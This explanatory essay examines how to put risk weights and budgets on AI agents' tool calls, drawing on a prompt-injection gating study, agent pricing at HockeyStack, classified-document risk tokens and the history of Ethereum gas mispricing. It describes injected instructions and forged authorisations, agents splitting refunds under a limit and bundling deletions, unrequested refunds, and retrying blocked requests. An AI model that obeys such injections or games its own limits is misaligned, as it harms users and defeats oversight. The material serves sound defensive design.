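Iyer and Suresh Babu wanted one irreversible action to cost more than two reversible ones. They describe 4 as the smallest whole number that achieves this, although 3 is already more than twice 1. Their method looks for a series of tool calls that leads from the present situation to the goal, and it picks the series with the lowest score:

score = (c₁ + … + cₙ) + λ(risk₁ + … + riskₙ)

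Here cᵢ is the ordinary cost of step i, which is 1 for every tool in their experiments, and riskᵢ is 0, 1 or 4. The operator sets λ according to how much risk matters. Iyer and Suresh Babu suggest that a personal assistant might use a smaller λ than an agent in a finance department, with the same labels for both.

The default for λ is 2, which gives a low (read-only) step a score of 1, a medium (reversible) step 3 and a high (irreversible) step 9. The method favors the lower total, so it chooses eight read-only steps or two reversible changes over one irreversible action. Three reversible changes tie with the irreversible action, and four score worse. Any table of weights implies trade-offs like these, whether or not its designer worked them out. An employee who would rather have the agent make ten edits than delete one file disagrees with these weights, which score the edits at 30 and the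 deletion at 9.

Changing λ changes the rates, even though the risk weights remain 0, 1 and 4:

| λ | Score of a medium step | Score of a high step | Medium steps that equal one high step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 3.4 |

The rate approaches 4 as λ grows but never reaches it, because every step also has an ordinary cost of 1. The office agent's ledger has no such cost, so its rate is always 4.

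Iyer and Suresh Babu say that the exact figure of 4 doesn't matter, because λ can be adjusted to compensate for a different figure, and that their results were the same with 3 and 5. This is true when the alternative to a high-risk action consists only of reading, but not in general. If the high tier drops to 3 and λ rises to 2.67, a high step still scores 9, but a medium step now scores 3.67 and three of them score 11, so the method would take the irreversible action where it previously had no preference.

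### What the tests measured

Besides the score, the method has a gate that hides every tool rated medium or high until a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, an agent asked to reply to a colleague can't see the tool for sending email until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can authorise the tool, the agent has to turn to a person.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks. In 80 of them, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had permission to use it. For each of these 80, they hid three malicious instructions in the text of an email or file, which gave 240 attacks. The test agent was a simple program that obeyed a malicious instruction whenever it could see the tool the instruction called for. When the agent could see every tool, all the attacks succeeded. An earlier method, which looks for the shortest route to the goal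 and ignores risk, let 25% through. Risk-Aware Causal Gating let none through. These two results stayed the same when each of seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, replaced the program.

The weights did not contribute to that zero. No attack succeeded at any value of λ, and the agent never saw an unauthorised tool, because the gate checks for authorisation whatever the score. The value of λ did affect how many tasks the agent finished. At 0.5 it finished 89%, because the method kept choosing a dangerous shortcut that the gate then blocked. At 1 and above it took the longer, authorised route and finished everything. The tests are therefore good evidence that the gate works, at least on tasks and attacks that its designers wrote themselves, but they provide very little evidence about whether a deletion should weigh four times as much as an edit.

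When Iyer and Suresh Babu let the malicious text forge the authorisation, 25% of the attacks succeeded again despite the gate.

They also acknowledge that tiers for single tools miss risks that depend on the sequence of actions. For the office agent, reading a customer list has a weight of 0 and sending an email has a weight of 4. If the agent copies the list into an email, the total is 4, the same as for emailing a lunch invitation.

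### A price list based on the cost of supply

Whoever sets the weights can avoid arguing about harm by charging for what each action costs to provide. Ethereum, a blockchain network, does this with a table of fees for computing operations. HockeyStack, whose agents research companies and contact possible customers, charges in credits. *We Made Our AI Agents Cost-Aware* (Gündüz, 2026), by HockeyStack's chief executive, lists the prices. Finding a phone number costs 10 credits, because phone data is expensive to buy and check. Finding a work email address costs 2, writing an email 3, and sending one 2.

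Sending an email uses fewer credits than writing it and a fifth as many as finding a phone number, even though it is the only one of these actions that a stranger will notice. Iyer and Suresh Babu's rubric would put sending in the high tier and a simple lookup in the low one. The credits, like Gmail's quota units, measure resources rather than harm.

Prices of this kind have one great advantage over harm weights: someone can check them against an invoice. Gündüz reports that the company raised the price of phone lookups to 50 credits, five times the real cost, to discourage their use. The agents, which could see the prices, stopped looking up phone numbers altogether, and sales campaigns that needed them failed. At 10 credits, the agents used phone lookups sparingly. A designer who doubles every harm weight for safety may cause the same problem, and would have no real cost to use as a guide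 in correcting the weights.

Free tools caused problems too. The agents could consult the company's own data without spending credits, and they began to call five or six internal tools in a row, just in case. Each call still took time and added text for the model to read. The company then charged 1 credit for any operation that used three or more free tools, which cut the unnecessary calls by 22%.

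### Risk budgets before AI agents

Classified documents posed a similar problem long before AI agents had budgets. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the military's classification system on behalf of the Department of Defense. Under that system, an official gives a document a level, such as Secret, according to the damage its disclosure could do. Only people with the matching clearance may read it, but nobody keeps a running total of the risk.

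Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the panel's complaint that people often gave documents too low a classification level because this made them easier to carry between meetings. The person choosing the level avoided inconvenience by setting it low, while the country bore the risk. A tool maker who labels a tool read-only is in much the same position.

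JASON proposed that the country first decide how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, then share more information until the expected loss reached that level. "We actually want to maximize information flow", the panel wrote, subject to the limit on risk. The agent's budget problem has the same form. Secrecy News noted that the report didn't address how the existing system serves the political and bureaucratic interests of government agencies, which would have had to set the new limits.

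The panel also wanted to rate the risk of each transaction, whereas the old system rated only the document. In an example reported by the Washington Times (2004), the panel considered it less risky to let a cleared person look at a document once on a secure screen than to give that person a paper copy. It proposed a unit called the token, equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day.

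Researchers at IBM and the Department of Defense turned this into a working model in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), which defines the risk of an access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. The system grants access without a charge if the risk is below a lower boundary and refuses it if the risk is above an upper one. In between, it deducts the difference between the risk and the lower boundary from the employee's personal line of risk credit. If the boundaries were 10 and 100, a request with a risk of 35 would use 25 units. Managers would periodically compare the employee's results with the risk credit used, and adjust the line of credit.

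Together, a free band, a running charge and a per-action limit are more flexible than the office agent's single budget. They still depend on estimates of probability and damage, which Cheng and colleagues admit are guesses. They argue that a conventional rule about who may read what is also a guess about future damage, and that putting a number on the guess at least lets people see and correct it.

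### Letting a market set the price

A personal line of credit raises the question of how much each person should get. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) proposed that employees buy and sell the tokens. Security officers would issue a fixed number of tokens and set a price in tokens for each request for information. An employee who didn't have enough could bid for more in an internal currency, and one with tokens to spare could offer them for sale. They would trade through a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer.

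Suppose Ana has 6 tokens and needs 10 to read a file worth 50 internal dollars to her work. Ben has 4 tokens and needs all of them to read a file worth 12 internal dollars to his. Without trade, Ben reads his file, Ana's tokens go unused and the company gains 12 dollars. Ana would pay up to 12.50 dollars for each of Ben's tokens, and Ben would break even at 3. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, and the company gains 50 dollars instead of 12. With many buyers and sellers, competition narrows that range.

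The resulting price estimates the cap's shadow price, which is what one more unit of permitted risk would be worth to the organisation's work. It reflects knowledge that no security officer has, such as how badly Ana needs the file. If each token stands for 1 dollar of expected damage and tokens sell for 8 dollars, the cap is probably too tight. If nobody will pay even 1 dollar, the officers have issued too many tokens. Molloy and colleagues add that trading records may expose spies, since a person who keeps buying expensive tokens but produces little work is either careless or working for someone else.

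The price doesn't show how much damage a particular file could do. Officers still have to estimate that for every request and choose the total number of tokens, based on a formal risk analysis, insurance or records of past behaviour. If they rate Ana's file at 10 when it should be 100, the market will still allocate it to the person who values it most. Molloy and colleagues assume that the officer is honest and rational.

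In simulations by Molloy and colleagues, the auction achieved 92–95% of what an ideal allocation could. Fixed allocations used only about 15% of the permitted risk, because many employees had too few tokens for any document they wanted and could not pass on the ones they had left. The researchers had no real data on leaks, so they drew the damage, risk and benefit of each document at random. They also kept each estimated risk within one standard deviation of the true one. The simulations therefore show how well a market can share out risk when the estimates are fairly good, but not when they are bad.

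A market also needs traders with the right incentives. An employee on a fixed wage has no reason to trade well, so Molloy and colleagues considered tying pay to trading profits, to the whole organisation's profits, or to how accurately employees predict their own profits. The system could discourage hoarding by charging higher prices to anyone who stockpiles tokens. They thought that paying employees based on how they performed relative to their peers would remove the advantage of colluding on prices. It isn't obvious what would replace wages if the traders were AI agents.

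One difficulty they left for later work is that a department might exaggerate the damage its documents could do in order to charge more for them. In a market where the owner of a resource collects the price, the owner is tempted to set the weight too high, whereas tool makers tend to gain from low weights because nobody pays them for the risk.

### Should the agent see the weights, or help to set them?

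An agent that knows the weights can take them into account when it plans. HockeyStack first tried hard caps, but its agents reached them halfway through a batch and left out the most valuable companies. It then replaced the caps with a price list in the agents' instructions. Gündüz compared agents with and without the list over four weeks and 12,000 runs. Agents with the list spent 19.8 credits per run, compared with 34.2 for the others, and made 68% fewer phone lookups. Both groups completed about 97% of their tasks, and the company rated the work 8.2 out of 10 with the list and 7.2 without it. The agents with the list also began to mention prices in their reasoning, which made their choices easier to review.

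But an agent that responds to prices will also respond to mistaken ones. HockeyStack's agents overused the free tools and began to merge several questions into one paid request, because they were charged per request and not per question. The merging saved the company money. With harm weights, the same habit would lead an agent towards whichever harmful action had too low a weight, even if the agent had no intention of cheating. Hiding the table of weights gives only limited protection, because an agent that has to stop before its fourth email can work out roughly how much weight an email carries. Hiding the table also brings back the problem of agents that run out of budget halfway through a task.

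The main reason to let AI systems help set the weights is that labelling tens of thousands of tools is more work than most organisations could pay experts to do. Tool descriptions alone are enough for a reasonable first attempt. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a system that reads a tool's description and rates the risk that the tool will pass hidden malicious instructions to an agent. Its ratings matched human judgements 83.6% of the time, averaged over four questions. Agreement was lowest, at 76.9%, on whether the tool cleans the text it receives. In most of those disagreements, the system rated the tool as doing some cleaning and people rated it as doing none. On whether an attacker could control the text, the system erred more often on the side of caution.

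Letting an agent set the weights for its own actions while it works is much riskier. *When Neither Side Confirms* doesn't count a flag that the model sets itself as confirmation of a destructive action, because confirmation helps only if the decision comes from outside the model. The same reasoning applies to weights, since an agent that mistakes the only copy of a contract for a duplicate will both try to delete it and give the deletion a low weight. If malicious text in an email caused the mistake, the attacker has in effect set the weight.

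Li and colleagues divided the work more cautiously. They kept the label when their three AI annotators agreed, and took the middle vote when the votes were one level apart. They reviewed the remaining 777 tools themselves, about 13% of the total. This saves a lot of work, but the human expert agreed exactly with only 60% of the released labels, which suggests that AI annotators can make the same mistakes, especially about personal data.

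The software could still let an agent ask for a higher weight while it works, but never for a lower one. The agent may discover something that the table's designer couldn't have known, such as that a file has no backup. An attacker could abuse this by persuading the agent to raise its weights until it ran out of budget. The agent would then stop and ask a person, and the delay is usually easier to recover from than the deletion of a contract.

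## What happens when an operation is priced too low?

Ethereum has a long public record of attacks on cost weights set by hand. Its developers first priced its operations in 2015, attackers exploited the most underpriced ones a year later, and the developers were still correcting the prices at the end of 2026.

### How gas works

Ethereum is in effect one computer that thousands of machines run together. Each machine, or node, keeps its own copy of the same records, which consist of small programs called smart contracts and accounts that hold money. A user sends a transaction to move money or run a contract. The network gathers transactions into blocks, and every node carries out every transaction in each new block, so no node can falsify a result without the others noticing.

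One badly written program could therefore tie up every node. To prevent this, Ethereum charges a fixed number of units, called gas, for each basic operation. An addition costs 3 gas, and a transaction costs at least 21,000 before it runs any program. The sender decides how much money to offer per unit and sets a gas limit for the transaction. A program that needs more than its limit stops partway, and the sender still pays. Each block also has a limit on the total gas its transactions can use. In September 2016 that limit was about 4.5 million.

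In an agent's ledger, the fee table would supply c(a), the transaction limit would be a budget for one task, and the block limit would be a budget per period that all users share. Gas measures resource use, but one person's use can harm everyone else because a slow block delays the whole network.

*Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (Yang, Murray and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Ethereum Foundation set the fee for each operation. The foundation timed each one on a single machine and charged about one unit of gas per microsecond of work. At that rate, a full block in 2016 would have taken about 4.5 seconds to process.

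### Two attacks in 2016

The operation EXTCODESIZE reports the length of another contract's program. It cost 20 gas, enough for 20 microseconds of computation, but a node often had to read from its disk to find the length. On September 22, 2016, Wilcke (2016) warned in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* that someone was sending transactions that called EXTCODESIZE roughly 50,000 times per block. Buterin (2016) reported the same day in *Transaction spam attack* that these blocks could take 20 to 60 seconds to process and that the network was producing blocks at a third to a half of its normal rate.

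The 50,000 calls used only 1 million gas, less than a quarter of a block's limit. If the disk reads accounted for nearly all the delay, each one took between 400 and 1,200 microseconds, 20 to 60 times the time its fee covered.

Buterin first asked node operators to keep more data in memory and to vote the block limit down to 1.5 million. The attacks were still going on three weeks later, when Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, recommended cutting the limit to 500,000, about a ninth of its original level. A lower limit reduces the damage an attacker can do in one block, but it cuts everyone else's capacity by the same share, and Swende acknowledged that ordinary users were struggling to get their transactions into blocks.

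By then the attackers had found another operation priced too low. SUICIDE, since renamed SELFDESTRUCT, deletes a contract and sends its remaining money to another account. If that account doesn't exist, the operation creates it, and every node has to store it. SUICIDE cost nothing, and according to *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2017), attackers used it to create about 19 million accounts. The slow blocks caused by EXTCODESIZE ended when the calls stopped, but these accounts remained on every node's disk.

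### The first repricing

Developers propose changes to Ethereum in numbered documents called Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs). Two days after the first attack, Buterin (2016) drafted EIP-150, *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations*, which raised the fees for eight operations.

| Operation | What it does | Old fee | New fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | Gets the length of another contract's program | 20 | 700 |
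| EXTCODECOPY | Copies another contract's program | 20 | 700 |
| BALANCE | Looks up an account's money | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD | Reads a contract's stored data | 50 | 200 |
| CALL, CALLCODE, DELEGATECALL | Run another contract | 40 | 700 |
| SUICIDE | Deletes a contract | 0 | 5,000 |

SUICIDE also began to incur a charge of 25,000 gas whenever it created an account. At 30,000 gas each, creating 19 million accounts would fill more than 120,000 blocks of 4.5 million gas. *EIP-608* (Beregszaszi, 2017) records that the change took effect at block 2,463,000.

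The fee for EXTCODESIZE rose 35-fold, to 700 gas, but the number of calls an attacker could make with the same gas fell only about 17-fold, because the attacker also had to pay for the instructions that repeated the call. When Chen and colleagues recreated the attack on a private network under the old fees, 4 million gas bought 92,494 calls, or about 43 gas per call including those instructions. With the fee at 700 and the other instructions' fees unchanged, the same gas would buy about 5,500 calls. If each took 400 to 1,200 microseconds, they would take 2 to 7 seconds in all, which is close to the 4 seconds that 4 million gas was meant to pay for.

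A second upgrade, at block 2,675,000, let nodes remove the empty accounts and corrected the price of EXP, which raises one number to the power of another. Benchmarks suggested that EXP was underpriced by a factor of 4 to 8, so *EIP-160* (Buterin, 2016) increased its charge for each byte of the exponent from 10 gas to 50.

The same upgrade dealt with another mispricing without changing the fee. The fee for calling a contract was constant, although longer programs took more work to load. *EIP-170* (Buterin, 2016) capped programs at 24,576 bytes. A flat fee is safer when a limit on each action caps the work it can require.

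### Did the new fees match the work?

Chen and colleagues tested the revised table on a desktop computer, using code from go-ethereum, a widely used program for running a node. They ran each operation 50 million times. Ordinary division took 10.4 seconds and signed division took 45 seconds, although both had the same fee. Signed division was slower because it needed up to 11 arithmetic steps, while ordinary division needed at most 4. Chen and colleagues suspected that EXP and SHA3, which computes a digital fingerprint of some data, were also too cheap. They measured only processor time, so their test did not cover the slow disk access that the EXTCODESIZE attack had exploited.

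To account for disk use, Yang and colleagues replayed real transactions from 2 million blocks after EIP-150 on a powerful server and an ordinary desktop. They timed every operation and divided the time by the fee. A result of 1,000 nanoseconds per unit of gas meant the fee was right.

EXTCODESIZE now averaged 142 on the server and 2,369 on the desktop, so even after a 35-fold price increase it was underpriced on the slower machine. BALANCE averaged 867 on the server, where nearly every lookup was fast enough for its fee, and 12,883 on the desktop, where only about one in ten was. Yang and colleagues worried that this would push people with modest computers out of the network.

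BLOCKHASH, which retrieves the fingerprint of a recent block, was the most underpriced operation. It averaged about 35 times the intended ratio on both machines. Yang and colleagues expected an upgrade called Constantinople to raise its fee from 20 to 800, which would have lowered the ratio to about 875, but the upgrade went live in February 2019 without the increase. The problem may have been less serious than it looks, because it came from how one C++ program carried out the operation, and another program could do it more efficiently.

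The result for division also depended on the program. In Yang and colleagues' tests, typical signed division was slightly faster than typical ordinary division on both machines. In Chen and colleagues' tests, signed division was more than four times slower. The two groups used different software and inputs, so one fee could hardly have been right for both.

### Why a correct fee goes wrong

Every new account or piece of stored data adds to the records that a node has to search. Yang and colleagues found that looking up one balance took an average of seven database searches, one or two of which had to read from disk. Searches that found their data in memory were about 100 times faster. As the records grew, the BALANCE operation became slower, but its fee stayed at 400.

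The same thing happened to SLOAD. *EIP-1884* (Swende, 2019) proposed raising fees again because stored data had grown so much. Its charts track how long SLOAD took relative to its fee. EIP-150 brought this ratio down from about 67 to 23, but it was back to its old level by around block 5 million. By block 7 million it was about 150, more than twice its level before EIP-150. Swende calculated that quadrupling the fee would bring the ratio down to about 40, and he expected it to rise again.

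Fees can also become too high. In the 2019 upgrade that carried out Swende's increases, developers also cut the price of a group of cryptographic operations. ChainSecurity, a company that audits smart contracts, explains that they did so because newer software performed these operations more efficiently.

The 2019 fees also turned out to be too low. ChainSecurity (2021) disclosed that an attacker could still use lookups to create blocks that took ordinary computers more than 70 seconds to process, longer than the worst blocks Buterin reported in 2016. The company had warned the Ethereum Foundation privately, and an upgrade in April 2021 fixed the problem.

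That upgrade replaced the single lookup fee with two. *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* sets a high fee for the first time a transaction reads a piece of data and a low fee, 100 gas, for each time it reads that data again. The first read may need the disk, but after that the node has the data in memory. The table gives the fee for a first read and the fees planned for the next upgrade.

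| Operation | Before EIP-150 | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | Planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | 20 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,100 |
| BALANCE | 20 | 400 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| SLOAD | 50 | 200 | 800 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

On the day of the first attack, Buterin suggested that a fee of at least 500 for each of these operations would probably be enough. EIP-150 set the fees for BALANCE and SLOAD below 500, and both rose above it three years later.

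### A fee that rises with repetition

Chen and colleagues concluded that some operation would always be underpriced as long as fees were fixed. They proposed a fee that rises when a transaction repeats an operation unusually often. For each operation, the threshold is

μ = max(b, average + m × standard deviation)

The average and standard deviation describe how often past transactions used the operation, b is a minimum that protects rare operations from rising too quickly, and m sets how much variation to tolerate. Up to μ uses, the sender pays the ordinary fee. After that, use number n costs

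ordinary fee + α^(n/μ − 1)

where α controls how steeply the fee climbs. Chen and colleagues set b to 5, m to 3 and α to 2. Honest users rarely call EXTCODESIZE, so its threshold is 5. If the ordinary fee is 700, the tenth call costs 702, the fiftieth 1,212 and the ninety-ninth about 457,000. In their test, 4 million gas bought 99 calls instead of 92,494. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance which operation is underpriced, and it gave similar protection against three further attacks built on other operations.

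To estimate the effect on honest users, they replayed 84 ordinary transactions from ten contracts. Fifteen cost more than before, but the total rose by only 0.018%. The sample is small and may not include the honest users who would suffer most, those with a legitimate reason to repeat an unusual operation many times.

The count also restarts with each transaction, so the scheme relies on the flat fee of 21,000 gas per transaction to discourage an attacker from spreading the calls over many transactions. At fifty calls per transaction, that fee adds 420 gas to each call.

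Ethereum hasn't adopted the idea, and the fees planned for 2026 are still fixed numbers. In one respect its developers did the opposite. Reading the same data twice in a transaction now costs less the second time, because the node does less work. Chen and colleagues would instead add a surcharge for frequent use, which they treat as a warning sign.

### The repricing of 2026

The planned fees are part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) explains that developers set the existing fees for a much smaller network, and that some are now too high and others too low. The developers want to raise the block limit to 200 million gas. A higher limit lets more honest transactions into each block, but it also lets an attacker fit in more underpriced operations.

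*EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the proposed changes and sets a target of 100 million gas per second. At that speed, a unit of gas covers 10 nanoseconds of computing time, a hundredth of the original microsecond. Developers had planned to raise the fees for purely computational operations that seemed too slow to meet the target. They then repeated the benchmarks with software that could do more work in parallel, found that every operation they examined was fast enough, and dropped the increases.

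Storage is getting much more expensive. Creating an account will cost 183,600 gas, up from 25,000, and nodes will count the gas for storing new data separately from the gas for running programs. Limiting the two separately makes sense because stored data takes up space for years, while a slow calculation occupies a node only for a moment. Developers declined a broader proposal to count every kind of resource separately.

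Another proposal closes a gap in the block limit. Ethereum refunds some gas to users who clear stored data, and nodes used to subtract these refunds from the block's total. A block could then contain more work than its limit allowed. If transactions used 220 million gas and received 20 million back, the block's total would be 200 million. Under the new rule, refunds for running programs would no longer make room for more work.

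Higher fees can also break contracts that worked before. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a replay of past transactions under the new fees. Most transactions gave the same result. Some ran out of gas but succeeded with a higher limit, and a small number failed even then. The contracts that failed typically had assumptions about gas written into their code. For example, a common way of sending money passes the recipient's program exactly 2,300 gas, which may no longer be enough for it to finish.

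In October 2026 developers postponed the upgrade's activation on Hoodi, one of Ethereum's test networks, to investigate these contracts, which the new fees would make vulnerable. They later decided to go ahead without changing the plan, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026) has scheduled the Hoodi activation for December 15. The new fees have not yet reached the main network.

### What carries over to agents

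As with a resource budget, the most harm an agent can do depends on the action with the most harm per unit of weight. Suppose the office agent has a budget of 12 and all its actions do 1 unit of harm per unit of weight. It can then do at most 12 units of harm. If editing the template for supplier payments has the ordinary edit weight of 1 but does 20 units of harm, the maximum is 240, however accurate the other weights are. The designer can correct that weight, but an attacker will then look for the next action with too low a weight, just as the attackers in 2016 exploited SUICIDE as well as EXTCODESIZE.

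A single fee for one kind of action can also be too low for some instances of it. A fee that covers the average lookup is too low for one that needs the disk, and an attacker can choose to make only slow lookups. Similarly, a weight set for the average deletion is too low for deleting the only copy of a contract. Ethereum can charge different fees for first and repeat reads because a node can check whether it has already read the data. The software around an agent could make a similar check, such as looking for a backup, before setting the weight for a deletion.

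Repricing can disrupt agents' honest work too, as HockeyStack found when it raised the price of phone lookups. A company could find such cases in advance by replaying old logs under the new weights, as Ethereum's researchers did with old transactions. Agents should cope better than smart contracts because an agent can change its plan or ask for more units, while a contract's code is usually fixed.

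But the logs would show only whether past tasks fit the new budget, not whether the new weights match the harm. Ethereum's developers can measure running time, and Yang and colleagues timed more than 8 million uses of BALANCE on each machine. The same methods would work for an agent's computing time or token use. But developers can't measure harm by repeatedly deleting a customer's files, and the harm from a single deletion may appear months later or depend on whom they ask. Ethereum's prices were repeatedly wrong even though its developers could time every operation, so harm weights are likely to be further off.

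Ethereum could also recover from its mistakes. The 2016 attacks slowed the network without stopping it, and the developers then corrected the prices and removed the unwanted accounts. If an agent wipes a customer database because the weight on deletion was too low, the company can raise the weight afterwards, but it can't restore the data without a backup.

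## How do splitting and bundling defeat a limit?

A table can give every individual action the right weight and still allow far too much, because an agent can often do the same work in more or fewer actions. Splitting means doing one large thing as many small actions, so that each has a low weight or stays under a limit. Bundling means packing many operations into one action, so that the weight is counted only once. An agent may do either without trying to cheat, because it is looking for the way to finish a task with the lowest total weight.

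### When a charge favours small or large actions

Let f(x) be the charge for one action of size x, where the size might be dollars refunded or files deleted. An agent that wants a total of x + y can take one action or two.

- If f(x + y) > f(x) + f(y), two actions cost less, so splitting pays.
- If f(x + y) < f(x) + f(y), one action costs less, so bundling pays.

If an action of size x costs x², an agent can lower its total cost by splitting the action, because one action of size 2 costs 4 but two of size 1 cost 2 in total. If the cost is √x, bundling lowers the total, because four actions of size 1 cost 4 but one of size 4 costs 2.

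Neither splitting nor bundling lowers the total charge if f(x + y) always equals f(x) + f(y), where f(x) is the charge for an action of size x. If charges are never negative, this requires a charge proportional to size, f(x) = kx, where k is f(1). For whole numbers, adding up equal parts gives f(n) = n·f(1). Since n actions of size 1/n must have the same total charge as one of size 1, f(1/n) is f(1)/n, and adding up these parts extends the result to every fraction. A larger action also never has a lower charge than a smaller one, because f(x + y) is f(x) plus something that isn't negative. A size such as √2, which is not a fraction, lies between fractions that can be as close to it as we like. Its charge must lie between theirs, so it can only be √2·f(1).

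*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) describes the same pattern in how a blockchain might divide rewards among the people who supply its computing power. If rewards are proportional to computing power, nobody gains by posing as several people or joining forces. Rewards proportional to the square of computing power discourage posing as several people but encourage joining forces, and rewards proportional to the square root do the reverse. The effects are reversed for charges, because an agent wants a low charge while these people want a high reward.

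Limiting harm requires less than exact proportionality. If f(x) is at least kx for every size, an agent with budget B can never do more than B/k in total, however it divides the work. For example, a charge of 1 plus 0.01 per dollar slightly favours bundling, but a budget of 12 still never allows refunds of more than $1,100. A limit on each action fails this condition at small sizes, where the charge is zero, and a flat charge fails it at large ones. (A limit on the average harm per step has a different weakness, since harmless steps bring the average down.)

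### A $1,200 refund in three parts

Suppose a customer-service agent may refund up to $500 at a time without approval, and a customer wants $1,200. The limit amounts to a cost weight of 0 on any refund up to $500 and an infinite weight on anything larger. The agent can't issue a single $1,200 refund, but it can issue three of $400 at a total weight of 0. Lowering the limit to $200 would only raise the number of refunds to six, and an honest customer owed $450 would have to wait for a manager.

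*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a $500 limit in Skilder, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against its role. The operator asked for an immediate refund of $1,200, and the agent was supposed to escalate the request without refunding anything. Six models made ten attempts each, and no refund above $500 went through. In nine of the 60 runs, though, the agent issued a $500 refund that nobody had asked for. The limit would not have stopped it from refunding the other $700 in two more calls.

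The obvious remedy is to combine the limit on each action with a running total. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. If the agent splits a $40,000 payment into eight parts, it can make only five of them that month. But a company with six legitimate invoices for $5,000 in one month can also pay only five. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, warns that an early call can use up authority that a legitimate task needs later. A simple total lets payments through in the order they are made, regardless of their importance.

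Somebody also has to decide what the total covers. A separate total for each customer doesn't catch refunds spread over several accounts, but with a single total for all customers, one large legitimate refund leaves less for everyone else. A total for each agent doesn't catch a payment that several agents divide among themselves.

A ledger can also charge more for each further dollar without rewarding splitting. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied a related problem in contests that pay people to improve a shared best score. If the organiser pays a $50 bonus for every accepted step, a contestant can split one improvement into ten steps and collect nine extra bonuses. They examined a rule that pays Φ(b) − Φ(a) for raising the score from a to b, where Φ is a curve fixed in advance. The values in between cancel, so ten small steps earn the same total as one large step.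 They proved that, among rules that depend only on where a step starts and ends, only rules of this form resist both splitting and merging.

A refund ledger could charge each refund by how much it increases Φ(t) = t²/100,000, where t is the total refunded so far. One refund of $1,200 then uses 14.4 units of the budget. Three of $400 use 1.6, 4.8 and 8, for the same total. If the ledger squared each refund separately, the three would use only 4.8. This is consistent with the proof that charges must be proportional, because that proof covers only charges that depend on an action's size alone, and these also depend on earlier refunds. However, later customers use up more of the budget. If three different customers are each owed $400, the third refund uses five times as much as the first. Zanolini and Le's proof also assumes exact scores, but a company can only estimate harm, even if it can measure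 refunds exactly.

A company can also require certain steps before any refund. In another test of Skilder, a refund was valid only after the agent had opened a ticket and the customer had declined both a free extension and a credit. Agents issued a premature refund in 5 of 30 runs when they merely had access to this policy, and in none when the software enforced the order of the steps. However, the enforced version blocked refund attempts in 12 runs, and in four of those the agent never completed a valid refund. With enforcement, 24 runs fully succeeded, compared with 25 without it.

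### Two hundred deletions for one charge

The office agent's table gives a deletion a weight of 4. Deleting 200 files one at a time would use 800 units, so a budget of 12 would stop the agent after three deletions. But a script can delete all 200 in a single tool call. If the ledger deducts the weight once per call, the script uses 4 units and leaves the agent with 8.

*R³-Bench* counts computing in the same way, with each command counting as one unit however many calculations it contains. The benchmark's tighter budget gives each model 20% of the commands it uses when it has no limit. A model that normally runs 50 commands therefore gets 10, but it can do as much computing as before if it packs five times as many calculations into each. The software prevents some bundling by blocking any command that works on more than one of the six problems. Bundling is harmless in this benchmark, and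 may even be good planning, but counting by the command would be dangerous in a budget meant to limit harm.

Charging for each file deleted would close this loophole. Before running a script, the software around the agent would then have to know how many files the script would delete, which might require a trial run on a copy. A legitimate deletion of 200 temporary files would also cost 800 units.

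A cap on the size of each action is easier to check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that checks an agent's calls from a separate machine, limits how many bytes the agent may write at once. If the office agent could delete at most ten files per 4-unit request, a budget of 12 units would allow at most 30 deletions. Deleting the 200 temporary files would take 20 requests and 80 units, so the agent would still need a person's approval. Deleting a single file would use no more units than before.

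People review the requests that exceed a budget, and the order they review them in can also reward splitting. Suppose that one request takes three hours to review and another takes two. If reviewers start with the shortest, they finish the longer one after five hours. If its sender splits it into two parts of an hour and a half, they finish both parts after three hours. Starting with the longest rewards bundling instead. Moulin (2008) proved in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* that every rule that doesn't use chance is open to splitting, bundling or both. His solution is to choose the last request at random, with probabilities proportional to size, and then repeat this for the rest. Reviewers then finish the three-hour request after 4.2 hours on average, whether or not its sender splits it. The drawback is that a five-minute question will sometimes wait behind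 a full day's work, even when it isn't part of a split request.

### Actions that cost nothing

Even with a proportional charge, no budget limits how often the agent repeats an action if the rate is zero. Iyer and Suresh Babu's rubric, like the office agent's table, gives reading a weight of 0, so reading 50,000 customer records uses no more of the budget than reading one receipt.

If each read had a weight of 0.01, a budget of 12 would allow at most 1,200 reads, so a legitimate task that required reading 2,000 receipts would stop partway through. A separate limit on reading would at least keep searches from using up the units for edits and emails, but someone would have to choose that limit too.

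A limit may also leave out refused calls. *aiAuthZ* doesn't count them, so that an attacker can't use up an allowance with requests that are bound to fail. But an agent can then keep trying variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. Counting refusals would limit these attempts, but it would also penalise an honest agent for a mistyped address.

### Harms that don't add up

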